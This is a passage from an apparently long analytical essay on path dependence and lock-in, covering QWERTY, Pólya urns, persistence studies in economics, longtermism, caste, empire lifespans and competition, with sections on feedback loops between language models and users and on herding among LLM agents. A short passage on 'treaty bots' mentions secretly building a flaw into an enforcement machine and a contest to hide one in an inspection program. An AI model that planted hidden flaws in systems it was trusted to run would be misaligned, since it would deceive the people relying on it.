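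Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy study lacked proper controls and that Dvorak had probably taken part in it. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government by Earle Strong, who retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout. The typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than a matched group who kept practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced many rivals in its early decades, in shops and in public typing contests.

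*Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), a later paper by Liebowitz and Margolis, distinguishes three kinds of path-dependence. The first is harmless, like the direction in which clock hands turn. The second leads to a worse outcome than an alternative would have, but nobody could have known that at the time. The third is remediable, which means that people know of a better option and would gain more from switching than it would cost, but still don't switch. Liebowitz and Margolis thought that only this third kind conflicts with ordinary economics, and they doubted that anyone had found a convincing case. If a switch is worth more than it costs, someone can usually profit by bringing it about, for example by subsidising the first buyers.

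Their criticism of the keyboard evidence is persuasive. QWERTY did persist, and an accident may well have favoured it over other usable layouts, but there is no good evidence that the world lost much as a result. *Generic Behaviour of Strongly Reinforced Polya Urns* (2016) nevertheless repeats the stronger claim, giving QWERTY's victory over the "superior" Dvorak layout as an example of the mathematics.

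Their test of remediability matters less for the long-run future. An accident with enormous effects would be acceptable under this test if nobody could have foreseen them, or if reversing them were impractical. The argument from profit is also weaker outside markets. People living a thousand years from now can't pay anyone today to choose better institutions.

Researchers can run the same market several times in an experiment, which they can't do with the history of the keyboard. In the Music Lab study of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs to separate groups of people online. Some groups could see how often earlier members had downloaded each song. Downloads were more unequal in these groups than in one where people chose independently, and different songs became hits in different groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*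 (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data. When the site listed songs in order of popularity, early choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent listeners did. When the songs were in random order, appeal was the better predictor.

The early accidents also faded somewhat. In 15 of the 16 groups that saw download counts, popularity matched independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Quality seems to have kept pulling the shares back, unlike in an urn where early draws have permanent effects, but the experiment was too short to show how far the correction would have gone.

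### Institutions

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that self-reinforcement is stronger in politics than in markets. A country usually has a single set of laws, so a better constitution can't win over citizens one at a time, as a better product can win customers. People in power can use it to change the rules in their favour. The founders of institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. Because it is difficult to tell which policy caused which result, voters and politicians learn from mistakes more slowly than firms do.

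People also adapt to the rules they have. Perles Ribes summarises Pierson as arguing that people who have built their plans and investments around a policy become a constituency for keeping it. A government could demolish an airport, but it can't cheaply rearrange the towns and businesses that have grown up around it. State pensions are similar. If today's workers pay for today's pensioners, switching to individual savings would require one generation to pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. This cost grows as more people depend on the scheme.

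In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) makes the same argument about science. Researchers spend years learning the established methods, reviewers judge new work by the standards in which they trained, and funders want preliminary results, which are easiest to get with existing tools. Mabrok concludes that scientists have probably settled on worse theories than they could have found. The argument relies on plausible mechanisms, since nobody can measure the quality of theories that don't exist. One of Mabrok's own examples suggests that useful ideas can overcome such barriers. The Cambridge establishment dismissed the circulation theory of lift, which Frederick Lanchester had proposed as early as 1894, but the British eventually accepted it because it helped engineers design aircraft.

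The urn model fits institutions less closely than products. A country doesn't adopt a constitution through thousands of separate purchases, and there is no obvious way to count the balls or measure the strength of the reinforcement. An early accident eventually vanishes if the power is even slightly below 1, and takes over completely if it is even slightly above. Nobody knows which is true of institutions, or whether the power has a fixed value for them at all. The model explains how small early advantages could become large, but it can't show that they have done so in any particular country.

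### How a new urn begins

An early accident lasts only as long as the process that reinforces it continues. VHS beat Betamax, but then DVDs and streaming replaced both, and the outcome of that contest now makes almost no difference to how people watch films. QWERTY passed from typewriters to computers and then to phones, because the investment that protected it was mainly in typists' skills, which they kept when the machines changed. A new technology therefore reopens the choice only if it makes the old investment worthless.

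A coordinated decision can also end lock-in. In 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night. No driver could have switched alone, even if the right side was better. Network effects hold people in place because each person has to wait for the others, so they are a weaker obstacle to a government that can move everyone at once. Accumulated skills and equipment are harder to overcome, because somebody has to replace them even if everyone agrees to change.

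Many shocks leave part of the old stock in place. Suppose a shock hits an urn of 700 red and 300 blue balls. If 70 red and 30 blue remain and Pólya's rule still applies, red's final share will probably stay within nine percentage points of 70 per cent. If only seven red and three blue remain, that range is about three times as wide, and the next ten draws resolve half of the new uncertainty. The moments after a great upheaval can therefore become a new branch point, but their importance depends on how much survives.

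Hila describes social equilibria as metastable, meaning they withstand small disturbances but can give way when conditions change. If shocks that empty the urn keep arriving at a constant rate, they act like the redraws in the two-state world, and self-reinforcement preserves accidents only until the next shock. We need historical data to estimate how often real shocks have erased the effects of earlier accidents.

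### Feedback between language models and their users

Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that are hard to correct.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly measures the number with some random error and tells the AI their overall opinion. The AI combines the opinions and reports the result to everyone. People treat its answer as independent evidence, though it partly consists of what they said earlier, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns these overconfident opinions, and the double-counting continues.

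Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's opinion and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong answer. In that case, the weight of old opinions multiplies each time they pass from people to the AI and back, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of information, so the earliest errors dominate, much as the earliest draws do in an urn.

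With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If an AI gave its users' combined opinions the weight of one independent source, (N − 1)λ₁ would equal 1 however many users there were, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI can find out without its users.

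Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on questions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that drew its views from theirs. On all four questions tested, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. But the instructions told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence. The convergence also doesn't establish path-dependence, because if the language model leans towards one side of a question, every run might end there wherever the agents began.

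Their evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers extracted the ideas in people's messages and measured the diversity of those ideas, mainly the ones about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward all three times a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures suggested that diversity fell after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

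This is weak evidence for lock-in, and Qiu and colleagues call it preliminary. They don't know why diversity fell after the updates, and something else may have changed at the same times. The topics people raise with a chatbot are a poor measure of what they believe, and a fall in diversity doesn't show that the remaining beliefs are false. A year of data also can't show that a change is irreversible.

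Research from 2026 supports parts of the hypothesis. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reviews evidence that when writers take ideas from a language model, readers rate their individual stories as more creative, but the stories resemble each other more. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* models the feedback between authors and language models and finds that more diversity survives in the long run if each author's model adapts to that author. Qiu and colleagues had argued that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, because a population can remain diverse while each person becomes harder to persuade.

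Groups of only language models show the effect of the starting point more clearly. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups tended to reach the truth if most of their initial answers were right, and a confident wrong consensus if most were wrong. Increasing the number of agents from six to 24 made no difference. As in Arthur's winner-takes-all market, an even split is unstable and the early majority usually wins.

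Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models, using separate populations of simulated listeners who read song titles and lyrics. When songs were ranked by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did for all 13 models. Unlike the human groups, these populations did not consistently correct themselves. The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to different songs and chose what to download. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, which probably makes herding more likely than in a mixed group. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were ranked by popularity, so the results for weaker models may not apply to later ones.

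## What the past shows about persistence and erasure

Economists study how long the effects of past events last by looking for natural experiments, in which a shock or an accident of geography affected some places but not others much like them. If the places still differ centuries later, the event probably had a lasting effect.

### Cities that lost their people or their purpose

The bombing of Japan in the Second World War created one of the clearest natural experiments. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, followed the populations of 114 Japanese cities. American bombers attacked 66 cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings, though the damage varied greatly among them. Most cities regained their size ranking within about fifteen years. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, notes that even Hiroshima and Nagasaki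 had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. He also cites Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland (2011), who found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Vietnam decades after the war.

The effects of the bombing on city size disappeared and the prewar pattern returned, so the same evidence shows the erasure of one event and the persistence of older ones. The pattern may have returned because each city had natural advantages, such as a harbour or a fertile plain, that would have drawn people there whatever its history. Or enough may have survived to rebuild from, including roads, land titles and residents who expected their neighbours to return. City sizes are ergodic if the first explanation is right, but under the second they depend on history, and the bombing left enough of the old cities in place to restore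 the earlier pattern.

Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied American towns whose original natural advantage had disappeared. Towns such as Richmond, Virginia, grew up where falls or rapids forced river traders to unload their boats and carry the goods overland. Canals and railways made the carrying unnecessary in the nineteenth century, but Bleakley and Lin found that the old portage sites still have denser populations than other places along the same rivers. People seem to have kept coming because other people were already there.

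A longer interruption can break this chain. *Resetting the Urban Network* (Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch, 2018) compares Britain with France after the fall of the Western Roman Empire. Town life in Britain ended almost completely, while many Roman towns in France survived in a reduced form. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, they stood on Roman sites much more often in France than in Britain, and the difference remains today. This persistence put France at a disadvantage, because the Romans had chosen many sites for their access to roads, while medieval trade went largely by water, which Britain's new towns could reach more easily. This is stronger evidence of a harmful historical accident than the story of the QWERTY keyboard, because Britain shows where French towns might have grown if the Roman ones had disappeared.

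The city studies suggest that a settlement can outlast the reason for its location by centuries if enough of it survives each shock. *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* (2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, likewise concludes only that history "(sometimes)" matters for where cities are and how large they grow.

### Forced labour, slavery and old hatreds

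Other studies trace modern poverty and attitudes to institutions that ended long ago. Under the mita, which lasted from 1573 to 1812, the Spanish rulers of Peru made villages inside a fixed boundary send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared places on either side of that boundary. Nearly two centuries after the mita ended, households just inside the boundary consumed about 25 per cent less than households just outside, and more of their children had stunted growth.

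Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) combined shipping records with records of slaves' ethnic origins to estimate how many people traders had taken from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people for their size are, on average, the poorest today. Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) found that members of the ethnic groups that suffered most tend to trust their relatives, neighbours and local governments less.

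Some claimed effects are older still. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) reported that German towns whose people massacred Jews during the Black Death, around 1349, saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s. Jonathan Schulz and colleagues (2019) linked individualism today to how many centuries a population spent under the medieval Western Church, which broke up extended families by banning marriage between cousins.

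### The problem of neighbours that resemble each other

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many results like these could arise by chance, because places near each other tend to be alike. A map on which height stands for present income would have broad hills and valleys, because rich towns mostly lie near other rich towns. A map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, would have them too, and a few of the hills on the two maps will often line up by luck. A standard test counts every town on such a hill as separate evidence, although together they amount to a single coincidence.

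Kelly used simulations to measure how misleading this could be. He scattered 200 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two unrelated random values, with neighbouring towns getting similar ones. Economists usually call an association significant if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is larger than about 2 in size, which should happen by chance in only 5 per cent of cases. It happened in about 20 per cent when the similarity between towns faded out over a tenth of the square's width, and in nearly half when the similarity reached three tenths of the way across. In the second case, the threshold would have had to be 5.5 to keep false alarms down to 5 per cent.

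Kelly examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals and judged that only about a quarter of the results were robust. Kelly's follow-up, *Understanding Persistence*, applied simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) retested one leading result from each of 30 studies. Conley and Kelly first accounted for broad regional patterns by fitting a flexible surface to the map. They then grouped the places into a few large blocks, usually four, and allowed for any resemblance between places in the same block. Only two of the 30 results were still significant at the 5 per cent level. One came from a study of folklore, and the other linked the Spanish Inquisition to present-day conditions in the same places.

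The table gives p-values for some of these results. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the one observed if there is no effect.

| Claimed cause and effect | Original method | Simple trend added | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and poverty in Peru | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Slave trades and poverty in Africa | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Slave trades and mistrust in Africa | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
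| Medieval and modern violence against Jews | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Western Church and individualism | under 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Inquisition and present conditions in Spain | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

The result on mistrust comes from 17,644 survey responses, but it rests on far fewer independent comparisons because people from the same region share much of their history.

### Replies to the objection

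Conley and Kelly stress that a statistically insignificant effect may still exist. Their full correction is cautious, since with only four blocks a t-statistic must exceed 3.2 to count as significant. For Nunn's study of poverty, they consider a lighter correction adequate, and it gives a p-value of 0.09. They retested only one result per paper, and others may hold up better. They think the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that the available data can't show which.

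The correction can also remove real effects. If slave traders impoverished a whole stretch of coast, the damage would be a broad regional pattern, and a surface fitted to the map would absorb much of it. The correction can't separate a cause that acted on an entire region from anything else the region has in common.

In *Persistence*, Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) defends persistence research, though he agrees that researchers have sometimes searched for significant results or credited the wrong cause. He finds studies more convincing if they measure nearly the same thing in both periods, such as hostility to Jews in 1349 and in the 1920s. He is more sceptical of a study that explains national incomes today by the technology of 1000 BC. That technology is a poor predictor of incomes at the time of Christ or Luther, so it is hard to see how it could predict modern ones. Also, in some of the regions,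 most people today descend from later arrivals.

Migration can help show how the past continues to affect the present. Voth describes work by Louis Putterman and David Weil (2010), who found that the age of the first states in a territory predicts its present income much better after adjusting for where people's ancestors lived. The United States had no ancient states on its territory, but most Americans descend from people who lived under one. The finding suggests that parents pass on habits or skills that favour prosperity. The past's influence can also stay in a place while its residents change, as in portage towns.

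In *Persistence*, Jaime Sevilla (2023) reanalysed seven well-known papers and reached a moderate verdict. He expects future studies of this kind to find that a one-standard-deviation difference in a historical cause goes with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations today. For studies that try to isolate causes, he expects about 0.11, which would explain only about 1 per cent of the variation between places. He rated the study of the Western Church as the strongest of the seven and found no spatial problem in it, but its association weakened in Conley and Kelly's later test. He judged Nunn's study of poverty too small to measure the effect well and estimated that it exaggerates the effect about threefold.

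The dispute over method has since become less polarised. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) offer software that detects and corrects for one form of the spatial problem, so a leading defender of persistence studies now helps others guard against false results. In *Historical Persistence*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen consider the main open question to be when persistence occurs.

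Kelly's objection applies mainly to claims that one thing caused a different thing centuries later. It doesn't cast doubt on the survival of languages, religions and city sites, which people can trace through records from one generation to the next. These features clearly preserve information about the distant past. It is still doubtful how much this information affects incomes, trust and other things that bear more directly on how well people live.

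### What the doubts imply about influencing the far future

Thorstad uses the persistence literature to argue against longtermism, the view that in a large class of decisions the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. He argues that for most actions, the probability of a long-term effect shrinks faster than the size of the effect grows. Suppose the long-term value of an action follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the value of saving ten lives. The chance that the action does at least as much good as saving fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance of an astronomically large benefit is too small to matter.

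If large lasting effects are this rare, researchers should struggle to find them, and Thorstad thinks they do. The bombing studies found no lasting difference where most people would have expected one. The positive findings are few, and Kelly and Sevilla have questioned many of them. Thorstad also notes that the events behind most positive findings had immediate effects about as important as their lasting ones. The slave trades, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people, whatever their effect on later incomes.

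Thorstad adds that even when an act has lasting effects, as the death of Bradbury's butterfly did, they may be about as likely to do harm as good, as far as anyone can foresee. The Roman destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but he doubts that anyone can say even now whether the change was for the better. Few studies have checked forecasts made twenty or thirty years ahead, and he knows of none outside narrow scientific fields that checked forecasts made centuries ahead.

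The argument from forecasting seems stronger than the one from persistence studies. If the data can't distinguish large legacies from small ones, the lack of firm positive results is weak evidence that lasting effects are rare. Studies that compare places also miss effects that all the places share. For example, the populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki recovered, but, as Thorstad acknowledges, the attacks also ended a major war.

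Thorstad allows that some decisions are exceptions, such as funding the Space Guard Survey. The United States spent about 70 million dollars on the survey, which has mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. If it prevented human extinction, its effect would be permanent, and we would have little doubt about what it had prevented. Thorstad's argument therefore counts against the idea that ordinary choices shape the far future. Evidence that the effects of most choices fade doesn't rule out a branch point, which would be an extraordinary period.

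### Separated continents

The nearest thing to a rerun of history began about 11,000 years ago, when rising seas covered the land bridge between Asia and North America. The peoples of the two hemispheres had very little contact until 1492. When the separation began, nobody in the Americas farmed, and farming had barely started elsewhere.

People in the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea each began farming independently. States arose in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, and in Mexico and Peru roughly two thousand years ago. People invented writing in Mesopotamia by about 3200 BC, in China by about 1250 BC and in Mexico during the first millennium BC. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztec capital in 1519, he found a ruler, priests, courts, taxes and a great market. Competition between neighbouring societies is one likely reason for these similarities.

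The details differed greatly. The Aztecs and the Spaniards had unrelated religions and languages, and a reader of Chinese could not have read Maya. Even so, the Chinese, Maya and Mesopotamian scripts all combined signs for words with signs for sounds, though the signs had different shapes.

The parallels also had limits. The Inca governed millions of people using records on knotted cords and, as far as anyone knows, had no writing in the usual sense. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figures, but nobody there built carts. Aboriginal Australians lived for some 50,000 years without forming states before the British arrived. We should therefore treat farming, states and writing as common outcomes that need suitable conditions. This conclusion rests on few cases, all involving the same species in the same warm period after the last ice age.

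This comparison suggests that a society's starting point has little effect on whether it eventually develops broad solutions to practical problems, but more effect on its arbitrary conventions. A difference between continents doesn't by itself show that a feature has persisted, though, because chance could produce the difference without any influence from earlier conditions. For languages, there is separate evidence of persistence, because English, Hindi and Russian still share features of a language that people spoke more than five thousand years ago.

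When separate societies develop the same things, the timing can also have permanent effects. Mesopotamia had writing more than two thousand years before Mexico, which is a small gap on a scale of a million years. But the hemispheres met before such gaps could close, and Europeans arrived with steel, ocean-going ships and diseases to which Americans had no resistance. Spanish and Christianity then spread over much of the Americas. If the meeting had come several thousand years later, both sides might have had similar technology, and the map of languages and religions could look very different.

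### How fragile history was

Gregory Lewis makes a similar distinction in *How fragile was history?*, which begins with the role of chance in human conception. A man's ejaculate contains about 100 million genetically distinct sperm, so if a couple had conceived even a minute later, they would almost certainly have had a different child, as different as a sibling. That child would have affected when other people met and had children. Lewis thinks it plausible that nobody alive today would exist if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the next morning.

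The broad outline of history seems much less fragile. Lewis doubts that replacing everyone with a sibling would have prevented farming or the industrial revolution. He expects that someone would eventually have discovered relativity without Einstein, but that nobody would have written *The Brothers Karamazov* without Dostoyevsky. He puts political ideas in between, since other thinkers might have proposed liberalism or communism. He thinks the major religions would probably be substantially different without founders such as Jesus, Muhammad or the Buddha. The history of the separated continents fits this ordering fairly well, although people on both sides shared the same human nature and the comparison can't test every kind of accident.

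A commenter on the essay objected that if traits are highly heritable, a replacement child would resemble the original more than Lewis's argument requires. Lewis answered that siblings often lead very different lives. Another commenter replied that siblings also differ in age, birth order and family role, so comparing them overstates the difference that chance at conception would make. The possibility that the replacement would be of the other sex is harder to dismiss, because many societies gave sons and daughters entirely different positions.

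Lewis concludes that we can steer the long-run future only if history has an intermediate degree of fragility, because our choices change nothing if it is too rigid and we can't foresee what they will change if it is too fragile. But a third reader used blackjack to show that an effect can be predictable even when its details aren't. A competent player wins about 49.5 per cent of the time, so the order of wins and losses looks random. Yet after 100,000 equal bets at those odds, the house will be ahead in about 999 cases out of 1,000. Someone could likewise influence a fragile history by slightly changing the odds of many events, but only if the bias persists and the person knows its direction.

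### Caste as a lasting change of trajectory

Some writers on the long-run future have proposed India's caste system as a real example of an avoidable, extremely long-lasting and morally important change in history's trajectory. The geneticist David Reich gives evidence that the system is old in *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018). Groups living side by side in an Indian village typically differ genetically two to three times as much as northern and southern Europeans do. To preserve such differences, some groups must have kept marriage with their neighbours below 1 per cent per generation for thousands of years. Even at 1 per cent, newcomers would account for about 63 per cent of a group's ancestry after a hundred generations.

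The separation was not always so strict. Priya Moorjani and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India*, found that different ancestral populations mixed widely between about 4,200 and 1,900 years ago. If strict marriage rules spread towards the end of that period, they are an example of a falling switching rate. Families had moved between groups fairly often, and then the existing boundaries became hard to cross for about two thousand years.

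It is less clear that the caste system was avoidable. Peoples related to those who brought Indo-European languages to India also settled in Persia, Greece and Italy, but none of these places developed anything comparable. So these migrations didn't make caste inevitable, but something else about ancient India might have. The system matters morally because the people at the bottom have suffered poverty, illiteracy and contempt, at least in the well-documented recent past.

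Even so, the caste system may not be permanent. India's constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability, though marriages between castes are still uncommon. Caste has lasted about two thousand years, a large part of recorded history, but if it soon disappears and civilization lasts a million years, it will have existed for only about 0.2 per cent of that time.

### Do civilizations grow old?

Political orders usually last much less time. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-run future of civilization, has remarked that the risk of collapse doesn't seem to rise with a civilization's age. The best-known evidence is Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), which uses dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled for 41 ancient empires. Their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years, which is the pattern a constant risk produces. At that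 rate, an empire of any age would have about a 37 per cent chance of ending within the next century, and only about one in a hundred empires would last a thousand years.

Forty-one empires are too few to exclude a moderate effect of age. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (Scheffer et al., 2023) analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that their risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. This contradicts Sandberg's remark for young states but supports something like it for older ones. Both results also depend on how historians date the end of a state. Rome, for example, fell in 476 or 1453, depending on whether the Byzantine Empire counts as Roman.

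Neither dataset shows a state's risk of disappearing falling with age. We would expect that decline if some states had achieved lock-in, because fragile states would disappear first and the permanent ones would make up a growing share of the survivors. Ancient rulers therefore seem to have had no reliable way to make their power permanent, although samples of this size could miss a few exceptions.

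These figures describe empires and states, not civilization as a whole. After the Western Roman Empire ended, its language, laws and church continued to shape Europe. Human civilization has never collapsed everywhere at once, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk of a global collapse.

### What a few thousand years can measure

Historical records can show that some effects fade within centuries, but they can't show that others last for millions of years. Suppose a feature of one society has stayed the same for 5,000 years. At the usual 5 per cent level of significance, this is still just compatible with a switching rate of 6 per cent per century. In the two-state world, that rate would erase half the trace of the starting point in less than 600 years. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one switch per million years would take about three million years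 of observation without a switch. Six hundred independent societies with 5,000-year records would be enough, but we don't have such records.

Averages can also hide a small permanent effect. Voth reports that countries' incomes in 1500 explain 20 per cent of the variation in their incomes in 1998, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. If the correlation started at 1 and faded at a constant rate, its half-life would be about 430 years, and almost nothing would remain after ten thousand years. But the correlation in 1998 would also be about 0.45 if 95 per cent of the initial correlation had a half-life of 400 years and the other 5 per cent never faded. With a hundred countries, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.1, so nobody could detect a permanent correlation of 0.05.

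Even perfect records would show only the rates at which past societies changed course. Every ruler had a normal human lifespan, and every institution depended on successors who could abandon its aims. If a new technology removed either limit, the old rates would no longer apply.

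## Forces that lead different histories to the same end

Chance can erase the influence of the past and still leave the outcome uncertain. In the two-state world with equal switching rates, A and B eventually become equally likely, whatever the starting point. If instead a world in B has a 5 per cent chance of switching each century and a world in A has only a 0.1 per cent chance, about 98 per cent of worlds will be in A in the long run, wherever they began. A is then an attractor, and any branch point has little effect on the long-run outcome.

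If real history has attractors this strong, the arrival of AGI may matter less than it seems, provided that nothing locks in an outcome before the attractors take effect. The main candidates are competition, technological discovery, moral reflection and extinction.

### Competition

Farming spread across most of the world even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* attributes this to competition. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of wild land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. The hunter-gatherers who lost moved away, died or took up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

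He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. The term doesn't cover compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, or competition that people set up for a purpose, as in markets and elections.

Assadi describes two ways competition could shape the very long run. If technology eventually stops changing, the practices that work best with the final technology may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what the competitors value, so that if their descendants ever gain the power to choose, they will choose differently. Digital minds, for example, could copy and modify themselves, and those most devoted to their work might displace the rest. Nick Bostrom has suggested that they might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. Robin Hanson has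 described space settlers who gradually lose out to rivals if they use resources for anything except further expansion. Hanson's scenario is close to what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call Darwinian convergence.

But Darwinian competition need not produce the same future in every history. It removes only the differences that affect who wins. It can even preserve an early accident if a trait does best where it is already common, as in Sober and Steel's model populations. Competition therefore makes histories converge only if one way of life beats all others from any starting point.

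Ultimate goals might also survive competition. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with the argument that a group with unusual values could do whatever wins in the short run, then pursue its real aims once it was safe from rivals. A patient group that wanted to fill the galaxies with music would have as much reason to claim them as a group that wanted only to multiply. Both would behave the same way until the competition ended, when they would start using what they had won very differently. The argument fails if the competition never ends or if it changes the group's values.

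### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the standard example of a country that turned away from a successful technology. European-style guns arrived in the 1540s, during a long period of civil war, and rival lords soon adopted them. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) tests whether gunpowder caused the "military revolution" of the sixteenth century by comparing Europe with Japan, where warfare changed in similar ways. In both places, armies grew and guns displaced older weapons. The Tokugawa family then ended Japan's wars and ruled the country from 1603 to 1867.

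According to Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the Japanese gave up guns and went back to the sword. A Kirkus reviewer called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The reviewer dated the change to 1637 and wrote that it lasted more than 200 years, until the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with his warships in 1853.

Japanese historians reject this story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) reports that villagers owned guns throughout the period, mainly for hunting and protecting their crops from animals. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. After a major revolt in 1637–38, the lord of another domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

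Japan largely gave up using guns against people. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other. Villagers who took guns to a protest fired them as signals. Peace also reduced the demand for better weapons, and the government controlled the main gunsmiths so tightly that they had little reason to innovate. So the example supports a narrower claim than Perrin's, that a society without military rivals can leave a weapon unimproved for two centuries. It doesn't show that a society can safely do so while rivals threaten it, because the Tokugawa had already beaten their rivals at home, and the sea protected them from most others.

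Guns became weapons again in Japan partly for domestic reasons. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, traces the change to the 1840s, before Perry's arrival, when people feared masterless samurai and other armed outsiders. But Perry's visit showed Japanese leaders how far their weapons had fallen behind. They bought modern ones abroad, and the factions in the civil war of 1868 fought with imported rifles. By 1905, Japan had defeated Russia with up-to-date ships and artillery. Two centuries without military competition made little difference to which weapons the country eventually used.

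### When competition stops deciding

Competition between societies seems fairly weak now. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though looser rules would probably help their economies compete. He gives two reasons why competition may get stronger. If resources are limited, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then push people back to subsistence. Technology also changes so fast today that the institutions best suited to one level of technology don't have time to displace the others, but they may if the changes slow down.

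He identifies three conditions that could let people choose their future. A world government could ban practices that almost nobody wants but that win out in competition. Separate states could agree to avoid such practices. Third, defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors. Tokugawa Japan had a single government at home and the sea as a defence, and lost the benefit of both when foreign fleets arrived. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't easily reach them.

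Small groups can reach agreements without a common ruler. Assadi notes that in the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided the sea into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Similarly, states have limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer by agreement.

Agreements about power are harder, because they may change who can enforce them. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some land. They could divide the land in that proportion and avoid the war, but the stronger country might use its share to demand more. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that the two sides build together to enforce a deal. One danger is that a side could secretly build in a flaw. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had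 to hide such a flaw in a nuclear inspection program, and the winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead.

Assadi combines the three conditions in a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each probability on the right is 70 per cent, an evolutionary future has a probability of at least 34 per cent. The calculation assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems, and that competition is certain to decide the future if all three conditions are absent. The true probability could be higher because a world government, for example, might have the power to choose and not use it.

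Assadi's conclusion that people need very confident beliefs to dismiss an evolutionary future seems slightly too strong. If each condition has a 63 per cent chance of being met when the previous ones have failed, the bound falls to 5 per cent. But the failures may well be correlated. States that can't agree to form a world government may also be unable to make treaties they trust, which would raise the second factor in the bound.

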